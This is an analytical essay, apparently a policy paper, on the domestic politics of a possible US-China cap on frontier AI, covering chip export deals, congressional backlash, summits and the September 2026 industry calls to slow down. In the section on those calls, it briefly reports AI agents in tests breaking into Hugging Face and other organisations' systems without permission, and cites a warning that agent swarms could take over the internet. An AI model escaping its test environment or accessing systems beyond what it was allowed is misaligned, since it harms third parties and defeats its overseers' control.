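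Compliance with an AI agreement would also be harder to check than compliance with nuclear treaties. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and the INF Treaty let inspectors visit sites in both countries. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that the 1963 treaty left out underground tests partly because experts were unsure they could detect cheating. A 1996 treaty that also banned underground tests won only 48 of the 67 votes it needed in the Senate in 1999. A large data centre is easy to see from above, but a photograph does not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Negotiators could follow Kennedy's example and limit only what they can observe, such as the size of data centres or the number of chips in them. That would be easier to defend in the Senate, though developers could still make more capable systems with the chips they were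 allowed.

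## Deals with China since 2025 and the reaction at home

Trump was making AI deals with China less than three weeks after he published the Action Plan, whereas Reagan signed an arms limit seven years after his party promised military superiority. Since then Trump has let American companies sell advanced chips in China, opened talks with Xi Jinping on the risks of AI, and agreed with him that humans should take part in major military decisions. If dominance language made every concession to Beijing politically damaging, some of that damage should already be visible.

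### The chip sales

The Action Plan recommended denying advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries, but the administration was already loosening its restrictions on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it had stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export limits. In July it told Nvidia that sales could resume. In August it made these exports conditional on Nvidia and its American rival AMD giving the government 15 per cent of the revenue. According to Semafor's *Trump's Nvidia deal draws backlash from lawmakers* (2025), the Republican head of a congressional committee on China objected that the deal gave Washington an incentive to let companies improve Beijing's AI.

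Trump went further in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, though not the company's best. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) quotes his announcement that Nvidia could supply "approved customers in China" and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with a case-by-case review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

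The department says it attached strict national security conditions, but it also heard the buyers' views on them. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that officials showed the company their draft early in 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for comments, and Teter relayed their position to American agencies on a call. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US on planned* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether officials accepted any of the suggested changes.

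On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export law to publish the licence records for AI chip sales to China, which his staff announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. About 272,000 of those were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

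Few of these chips seem to have arrived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that none had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. One reason, according to an August filing by Nvidia, was that the Chinese government had restricted purchases. Nvidia later stopped shipping H200s to China. Trump's large concession therefore had little practical effect, and the records that angered Congress listed permissions rather than deliveries.

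On 16 November, the day Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres in other countries, which the rules on physical exports did not stop. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them.

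Officials will consider applications above the threshold case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Even so, the administration was willing to regulate Chinese use of computing power by quantity and to make suppliers find out who the users were. A mutual cap would require similar measurements inside the United States.

### Selling chips, and refusing to sell them, to stay ahead

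Officials defended the sales as a route to dominance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology. In his December post on the H200, Trump promised to keep America's lead in AI.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the argument at more length in a statement to Congress on 1 December 2026. He wrote that a total ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, and that the United States must not cede leadership in AI infrastructure. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales to* (2026) reports that members of the administration support his position and notes that Nvidia has a financial interest in it. The argument fits the Action Plan's emphasis on having the largest "AI ecosystem", since a Chinese engineer who writes software for Nvidia's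 chips is, in a sense, part of the American ecosystem.

Other officials used the same goal to argue for restrictions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that America's lead "has to be sustained" and that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the 16 November rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026). Four days after the rule's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" in the contest with China.

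If a president can cite dominance to justify both selling a chip and banning its sale, the word does not constrain him much, and he could also use it to justify a cap on frontier AI. But people might not believe him, since many of the Republicans most concerned about China never accepted that selling it chips would keep America ahead.

### The reaction in Congress

The sales did Trump little political harm at first. Late in 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the Gain AI Act, a proposal to give American companies priority over Chinese companies in buying advanced chips. With the White House's support, Nvidia got the proposal removed from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to*. When Trump then cleared the H200, most Republicans stayed quiet, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress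 the mandate to lock in export controls*.

Some of them were not content, though. In January 2026 Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act. The original version would give Congress 30 days to block certain sales by passing a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. Ten months after the committee's vote, the act was still not law.

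On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China obtain restricted Nvidia chips, and she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang says he never believed she was one. He resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take him back.

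Daily Maverick's *China's access to some Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, now saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for limits on chip exports. By 3 December the responsible leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three chip bills into the new defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

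| Bill | Main provision | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain AI Act | American buyers get first call on advanced chips | Removed from the 2025 defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips must have location tracking or inventory monitoring | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
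| Match Act | Allies must match American limits on chipmaking equipment or face American controls | Cleared, with softer rules on maintenance |
| Remote Access Security Act | The Commerce Department may license the rental of computing power | Passed by the House as a separate bill |

This is the clearest political setback Trump has suffered over a deal with China on AI, though it is smaller than it looks. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act's sales ban starts one generation above the H200, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips. The act would turn his stated policy into law and take away his freedom to change it.

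Republicans directed much of their anger at Lutnick. Some senators, including Thom Tillis, called for his resignation, and the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee threatened him with a subpoena when Lutnick cancelled his testimony. Attack of the Fanboy's *GOP senators call for Howard Lutnick's resignation*, which relays reporting by The Hill, says he then agreed to a public hearing on 17 December. The senators had reason to question him, because his department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed. But Trump had cleared the H200 himself, and he was forgiving about the delay. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that he suggested Lutnick might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it".

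This supports the earlier suspicion that few Republicans would want to accuse their own president of inconsistency. Criticizing a cabinet secretary was safer. But a president who signed a cap on frontier AI in front of cameras would find it harder to let a subordinate take the blame.

Critics spoke mostly about national security and technology, and said little about broken promises. Republican Senator John Cornyn feared that the country had "given away the crown jewels". Republican Congressman Michael McCaul said, "We are arming China by selling these chips," according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales as Beijing's AI* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, complained that the administration had put "our national security and technology edge at risk". Two other Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, argued that the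 25 per cent payment was an unconstitutional tax on exports.

All of them could have objected in the same words if Trump had never mentioned dominance. Their complaints are mainly about policy losses (P) and show little sign of an audience cost (A). Meeks comes closest to measuring Trump against his own goal, but even he does not accuse Trump of abandoning it.

The timing of the reaction is harder to interpret. Trump made the promise in January 2025 and cleared the H200 that December, but the strongest reaction came 11 months later, when hardly any chips had been delivered. One explanation is that few people follow export licences, while a scandal involving a suspected spy and a famous businessman was easier to follow. The suspected espionage would also have angered legislators whatever they thought of the H200. Republicans had also just lost both chambers of Congress under an unpopular president,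 so they had less reason to defer to him and a good reason to write their own terms into law before Democrats took over in January.

These explanations are probably all partly true, and the same combination could affect a cap. Senators might accept an agreement calmly, then turn against it a year later if a newspaper found a hidden Chinese data centre. The president would then be defending a deal he had already signed, perhaps after a bad election.

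The new laws could also make a cap harder to negotiate. China wants better chips, and a president might have offered them in return for a lower Chinese ceiling on training runs. The Business Times expects the bills to turn export controls from "an executive bargaining chip" into law that no president could trade away. A president would also have less to offer senators. Lau and colleagues calculate that a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes in the new Senate. Jim Banks, the Republican behind both the Gain AI Act and the Senate's version of the AI Overwatch Act, is the kind of specialist whose endorsement could persuade others. A president could have offered him chip controls in return for that endorsement, but Congress may soon have given him those controls already.

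Such concessions to hawks can interfere with diplomacy. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the November rule by threatening countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two governments kept talking, and Xi welcomed Trump warmly that week. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist the newspaper interviewed, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls. If Xi shares that view, he might prefer to settle the terms of a cap with Trump rather than wait for the next president.

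What voters thought of the sales is less clear. None of the poll findings discussed earlier concerns the sales, and the scandal broke only five days before the midterm elections on 3 November. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. AI may therefore influence votes more than the earlier polls suggested. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons, and the answers do not show how many voters had China in mind.

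### The September summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington from 24 to 26 September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l* (2026), they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of super intelligence and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Bessent had worked on the idea with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, with the modest official aim of letting each country warn the other of threats related to the technology.

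The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced much the same measures in a one-page statement, but the two leaders described their aims differently. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Afterwards he told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes". He also ruled out sharing the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* reports that he put the American lead at one to two years.

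Neither the channel nor the dialogue seems to have provoked a bill or a vote in Congress. Analysts told CBS News that the summit's working groups were useful because they could keep disputes from escalating. Supporters of AI dominance had little to attack, since the agreement did not limit what American developers could build. It also competed for attention with tariffs, Iran and a Chinese promise to buy American coal.

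Trump's comments suggest another reason for the muted reaction. He treated the American lead in AI as a reason to concede very little, so the agreement may have been uncontroversial because he had already ruled out anything bolder. The summit does not show whether his public promises or his own dislike of limits made him so cautious.

The terms of the incident channel were also vague. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Requiring OpenAI or Google to report accidents to Beijing would be a better test of domestic opinion than the channel is.

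According to the fact sheet, the next exchange would take place by November. The Korea Times took this to mean the meeting Trump and Xi were planning at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. They met there on 19 November and discussed AI, and the Chinese account included a pledge of more cooperation on it. If that conversation counts as the exchange, the two governments met their deadline. There appears to be no public report of a separate session where officials or scientists worked through the risks, and no American critic of the chip sales seems to have complained about the lack of one.

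### Humans in military decisions

Bessent announced the military understanding on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader and looser account. It reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has defined a major military action or explained how it would check compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes.

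CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could agree to the military rule and still win the AI race. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him replying that these were "two very different" matters. He said that America was ahead in the race and that its laboratories had to "continue at the frontier" as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He said the military rule had "nothing to do with competition".

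That defence works for a rule on how AI is used, but it would not work for a cap, which would restrict the laboratories that Bessent wanted to keep at the frontier. To defend a cap, a president would have to argue that it helped America compete or that safety mattered more than competing, and Bessent avoided both arguments.

On the day Trump promised joint guardrails, he also told reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins." He evidently saw no contradiction. He had told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that were "going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition was about money rather than supremacy. If he meant it, a cap that let Stargate's investors make a profit might trouble him less than one that left America ahead but ruined them.

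The understanding seems to have met no organised opposition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy institute, told VOA that he agreed with it because commanders under wartime pressure might otherwise rely on machine recommendations. He wanted clearer limits on which decisions humans must make. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, had introduced two bills to preserve human judgement in the armed forces, so at least some of Trump's opponents already wanted a similar rule. Supporters of military AI had not visibly lost anything. On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) had announced plans for a new autonomous warfare command, and there was no sign that he would have to drop them.

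Many people may not have heard about the understanding. Bessent described it on television the day after Mast released the licence records, during the fight over Nvidia's leadership. There was no text for senators to read or newspapers to print. The silence is therefore weak evidence of whether voters and legislators would forgive an agreement they had noticed and disliked.

Trump has so far combined promises of victory with talks, a vague channel and a rule on military use, without much visible political damage. He has not asked an American company to train a smaller model than it wanted to, so these agreements never tested the promise that would be hardest to keep under a cap. The chip sales came closer to testing it because they could have helped Chinese developers catch up, and he met resistance over them.

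An equal ceiling on training runs would give opponents a number to quote, as the licence records did. But the president could reply that China had also accepted a limit, which he could not say about the H200.

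## The 2026 calls to slow AI and Washington's response

None of Trump's agreements with Xi limited what American companies could build. In September 2026, the heads of several of those companies asked to slow down together. Their request gave Trump a reason to reconsider the AI race, and his reply is the best evidence so far of how he treats his promise of AI dominance.

### What the companies asked for

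In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Employees of AI companies called for slower AI development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

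Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay on 12 September warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he wanted companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down jointly. Trump had made that supremacy a national policy goal. Amodei thought one company acting alone would achieve too little, so he also called for democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

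Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly endorsed the essay. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it too, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. The endorsements committed them to little, though Altman promised to copy Anthropic's plan to bring in third-party evaluators. The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* raised doubts about how far any of these leaders would hold back their most profitable models while competing with Chinese rivals.

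### Trump's answers

Reporters put the question to Trump the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also argued that winning would help deal with the risks. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

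On 14 September Trump called Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. "It's a hoax," Trump told the audience, adding that robots were not going to take over the world. On social media he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

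Trump said on 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, that America would not be "putting on brakes". ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports his reasoning. He compared the fear of AI to warnings about global warming and to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, both of which he considers hoaxes. He claimed that the people who wanted brakes were trying to halt American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". By this reasoning, the size of the lead is a reason to distrust anyone who wants to slow AI.

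Three days later Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord is voluntary for now, though Trump called it morally binding and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating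 them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Trump put it in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The Force has 120 days to report, so its deadline would fall in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers both standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The members will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts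 to get round safeguards. Such a requirement would be binding but would not limit the size or ability of any model.

Trump gave his firmest refusal in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit Xi was chairing. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told the Asia-Pacific leaders, "and we won't allow that to happen". His reason this time was prosperity. He said Americans had invented the technology and he did not want to destroy its potential. In the same speech he called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The next day he promised joint guardrails with Xi.

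| Amodei's request | Washington's response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny of each company | Accepted in the accord, but with no common auditor or test method |
| A joint slowdown by the companies | Refused |
| Safety standards shared among democracies | A declaration with nine partner countries on protecting technology and supply chains |
| Negotiations with China | A dialogue, an incident channel and a promise of guardrails |

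The missing auditor matters because the companies will work out standards among themselves, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Two auditors could therefore use different tests and reach conclusions that nobody could compare. Even so, Trump accepted much of what Amodei proposed, but refused the part that would slow American companies down.

### Belief, backers or the pledge

Trump may think that limits on AI are wrong. If so, he would have refused a slowdown even without the promises of dominance. He would dispute the danger and make exceptions only where he saw a specific threat.

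The record is consistent with a president who takes hacking seriously but not the prospect of an AI takeover. He called the warnings a hoax, which is a claim about the facts. His administration did restrict AI in June 2026, when it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks, but it did so because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity protections. Garekar points out that it had to use export control law, since Congress has passed no law on AI safety. In the inequality B > P + A, such a president would see little benefit (B) in a cap and would refuse it even if the audience cost (A) were zero.

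If Trump were serving the companies that support him, his policy should have changed when theirs did. In September some of the industry's most powerful people asked for a slower pace, and he responded by mocking their business sense. His former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect an established company from newer rivals. Sacks also suggested that laboratories wanted to slow down partly to avoid lawsuits over cyberattacks.

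But chipmakers' interests differ from those of the laboratories. A laboratory might do well under a cap that held back its competitors, whereas Nvidia sells chips to all of them and would probably sell fewer. Huang has dismissed the risks as overblown. He was on the phone with Trump when Trump called them a hoax, he sat beside Trump at the signing of the accord, and in November Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. The accord also suits chipmakers, because a company can hire an auditor and still buy as many chips as before. Trump's later objection to rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" also suggests that the interests of chipmakers and investors may explain part of his refusal, even though the wishes of the laboratories do not.

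A president who feared being accused of breaking a pledge would retreat quietly, avoid repeating promises he might need to abandon, and sometimes reject a measure he privately thought sensible.

The best evidence for this is an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It revived, in voluntary form, the government review of powerful models before release that he had ended 17 months earlier when he revoked Biden's safety order. He signed it without a livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The wording also disguised the change. In the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump declared that America leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation" with burdensome rules. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order, the White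 House promised that the country would continue "to dominate globally".

A president may also skip a ceremony because the subject bores him. By the end of September, Trump was promoting safety controls on camera. He probably would not have invited the whole industry to a lunch to celebrate them if he had been worried about looking inconsistent.

Trump keeps repeating the promise, which is even harder to reconcile with that fear. Nixon replaced "superiority" with "sufficiency" three years before he signed his arms limits. Trump has had ample opportunity to make a similar change but has kept talking about winning. His reported answers on AI also don't include the argument that he must keep his word from 2025, though politicians seldom admit to that kind of motive.

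Trump's beliefs therefore best explain his refusal. The interests of investors and chipmakers are a plausible second explanation, and there is little sign that the pledge itself held him back. But all three explanations predict that he would refuse a slowdown in September, so his refusal does not show how large an audience cost he expects. It would be better evidence of that cost if he had accepted that frontier AI was dangerous and still would not limit it.

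Basu thinks Trump increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy, which complicates the ranking. If so, signing a cap could hurt Trump even if no voter minded, because it would damage his own idea of what he had achieved. That would be true even though he cannot run again, but it would not apply to a successor.

### Repeating the promise

Whatever Trump's motives, each new statement gives the public another promise to remember. The 2025 language would have faded if he had stopped after the Action Plan. But in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), a November order on AI for science, he wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance". A month later, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he tied AI leadership to "dominance across many domains". The June fact sheet followed, and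 then the remarks in Ireland, Washington and Shenzhen.

The official wording has become a little milder. In October and November 2026 Trump spoke of leading the world in SI, after earlier demanding "unchallenged" dominance. A country could accept a cap and still lead, so a future president would find the newer phrase easier to reconcile with an agreement.

His refusals have become more specific, however. The order of January 2025 set a goal and did not rule out any way of reaching it. "Not putting on brakes" rules out slowing down, and "anything to control or stifle SI" would cover almost any cap. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, the penalty was about 15 points for a vague threat and 24 for a specific one. Suppose 30 per cent of the public would have noticed a breach of the vague 2025 promise and 45 per cent would notice a breach of the newer one. (Both shares are invented.) The overall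 loss would rise from

0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points to 0.45 × 24 = 10.8 points

The example shows only how repetition and sharper wording can increase the cost together.

Trump could say that his Shenzhen speech never ruled out a private bargain with Xi, because "globalist" usually refers to bodies such as the United Nations. But the second half of his sentence, about "anything" that controls SI, has no exception for bilateral deals. He does accept some international arrangements. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine other countries, including India, Japan and Britain but not China, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

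In his order of 29 September, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, Trump told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for everything the law already defines as artificial intelligence. Specialists normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the new name could cause confusion. A proposal to ban superintelligence, meant to cover only hypothetical future machines, would also cover spam filters under the government's usage. Opponents of a cap could exploit this, and a negotiator would have to define the term carefully. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

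### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, according to Miller's *Balance of power latest* (2026). They will have at least 54 senators, and CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026) projected that they would hold 251 to 268 of the 435 House seats.

| What Congress would be doing | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agreed |
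|---|---|---|
| Approving a treaty | 67 senators | 11 to 13 |
| Passing a law to enforce a cap that Trump supported | 60 senators and 218 representatives | 4 to 6 senators, no representatives |
| Imposing a cap over Trump's veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 11 to 13 senators, 22 to 39 representatives |

(The treaty and veto figures assume that every member votes.) The easiest political route for Trump would therefore be an informal understanding with Xi and an ordinary law to bind American companies. He would need only a handful of Republican senators, since Democrats could supply the other votes. Congress would have great difficulty imposing a cap against his wishes. He told reporters the morning after the election, "I have the power of the veto", according to Prothom Alo's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*.

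Several Democrats would have trouble opposing a limit. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause. Senator Chris Coons, who helped introduce a bill protecting AI whistleblowers, called in September for "real guardrails before AI goes off the rails". Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, convened House Democrats that month to discuss possible action. Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer have criticised the Force for lacking authority from Congress or concrete protections. They complain that Trump has done too little, which an enforceable cap would partly address.

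Democrats might still prefer that Trump not get credit for an agreement. Barack Obama said at a fundraiser in September that Democrats should make AI oversight a central campaign issue, and an agreement signed by Trump could take that issue away before the 2028 election. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has promised to wrap Trump in "legislative razor wire". Some Democrats also care about the AI race. Gregory Meeks, who accused the administration of risking the country's "technology edge" by selling chips, could make the same accusation about an agreement that set equal limits.

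Among Republicans, the critics of the chip sales are the most likely to punish a president who agreed to parity with China. Brian Mast and Jim Banks have already written bills to restrict what Trump can offer Beijing. Ted Cruz has argued that America must beat China by out-innovating it. Mike Johnson has taken a position in between, accepting in September that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" but insisting that the country must not "lose our edge" to China, according to Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. He could therefore defend a proportional cut but would have a reason to oppose an equal ceiling. His support may soon give the president less protection, because he plans to step aside as House Republican leader.

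Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, might help to sell a modest agreement. On 13 September, while Trump was blaming "negative forces", Hassett called Amodei's safety proposals "actually pretty sensible" on Fox News. He was talking about steps for the private sector, such as letting independent observers examine models, so his praise was not support for a cap. But it suggests officials can praise safety measures without rejecting the AI race.

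### Donors and investors

AI companies and their backers have funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards.

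Brockman has since changed his position. He signed the accord for OpenAI, and in November he and Altman proposed their own limits on frontier AI. A president who signed a cap could cite him as someone in the industry who came to support limits. But politicians who won office with help from opponents of regulation may keep their views even though one donor has changed his, and Andreessen Horowitz could keep funding the campaign without him.

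Investors have more at stake than donors. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu reports that Anthropic laid out a path to more than $2 trillion in its leaked IPO prospectus, where it also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who buy at those prices expect much larger sales of much better models. If a cap made that growth less likely, they would quickly lose money and have good reason to complain to the White House. Their losses would count as policy losses (P).

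The same companies are asking for restraint, which weakens the usual argument that limits are hostile to business. Altman said OpenAI would delay its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". But a chief executive who welcomes a pause that applies equally to every company may still fight hard over its length, or over a limit that suits a rival's methods better.

Supporters and opponents of a limit on frontier AI can both cite Stargate. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank said that the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was running. They announced five more sites, bringing the planned total to nearly seven gigawatts of power and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Most of that had not yet been built, so the figures mainly describe planned rather than completed work. With each finished site, more workers, lenders and local tax bases would suffer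 if a cap reduced demand for computing power.

But in the Quinnipiac poll that found broad support for stricter guardrails, 73 per cent of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. Superville and Tang describe candidates of both parties avoiding the subject and towns trying to block data centre construction over farmland, water and electricity bills, while Trump has continued to support it. If a cap led Stargate's backers to cancel a site, some nearby residents would welcome the decision.
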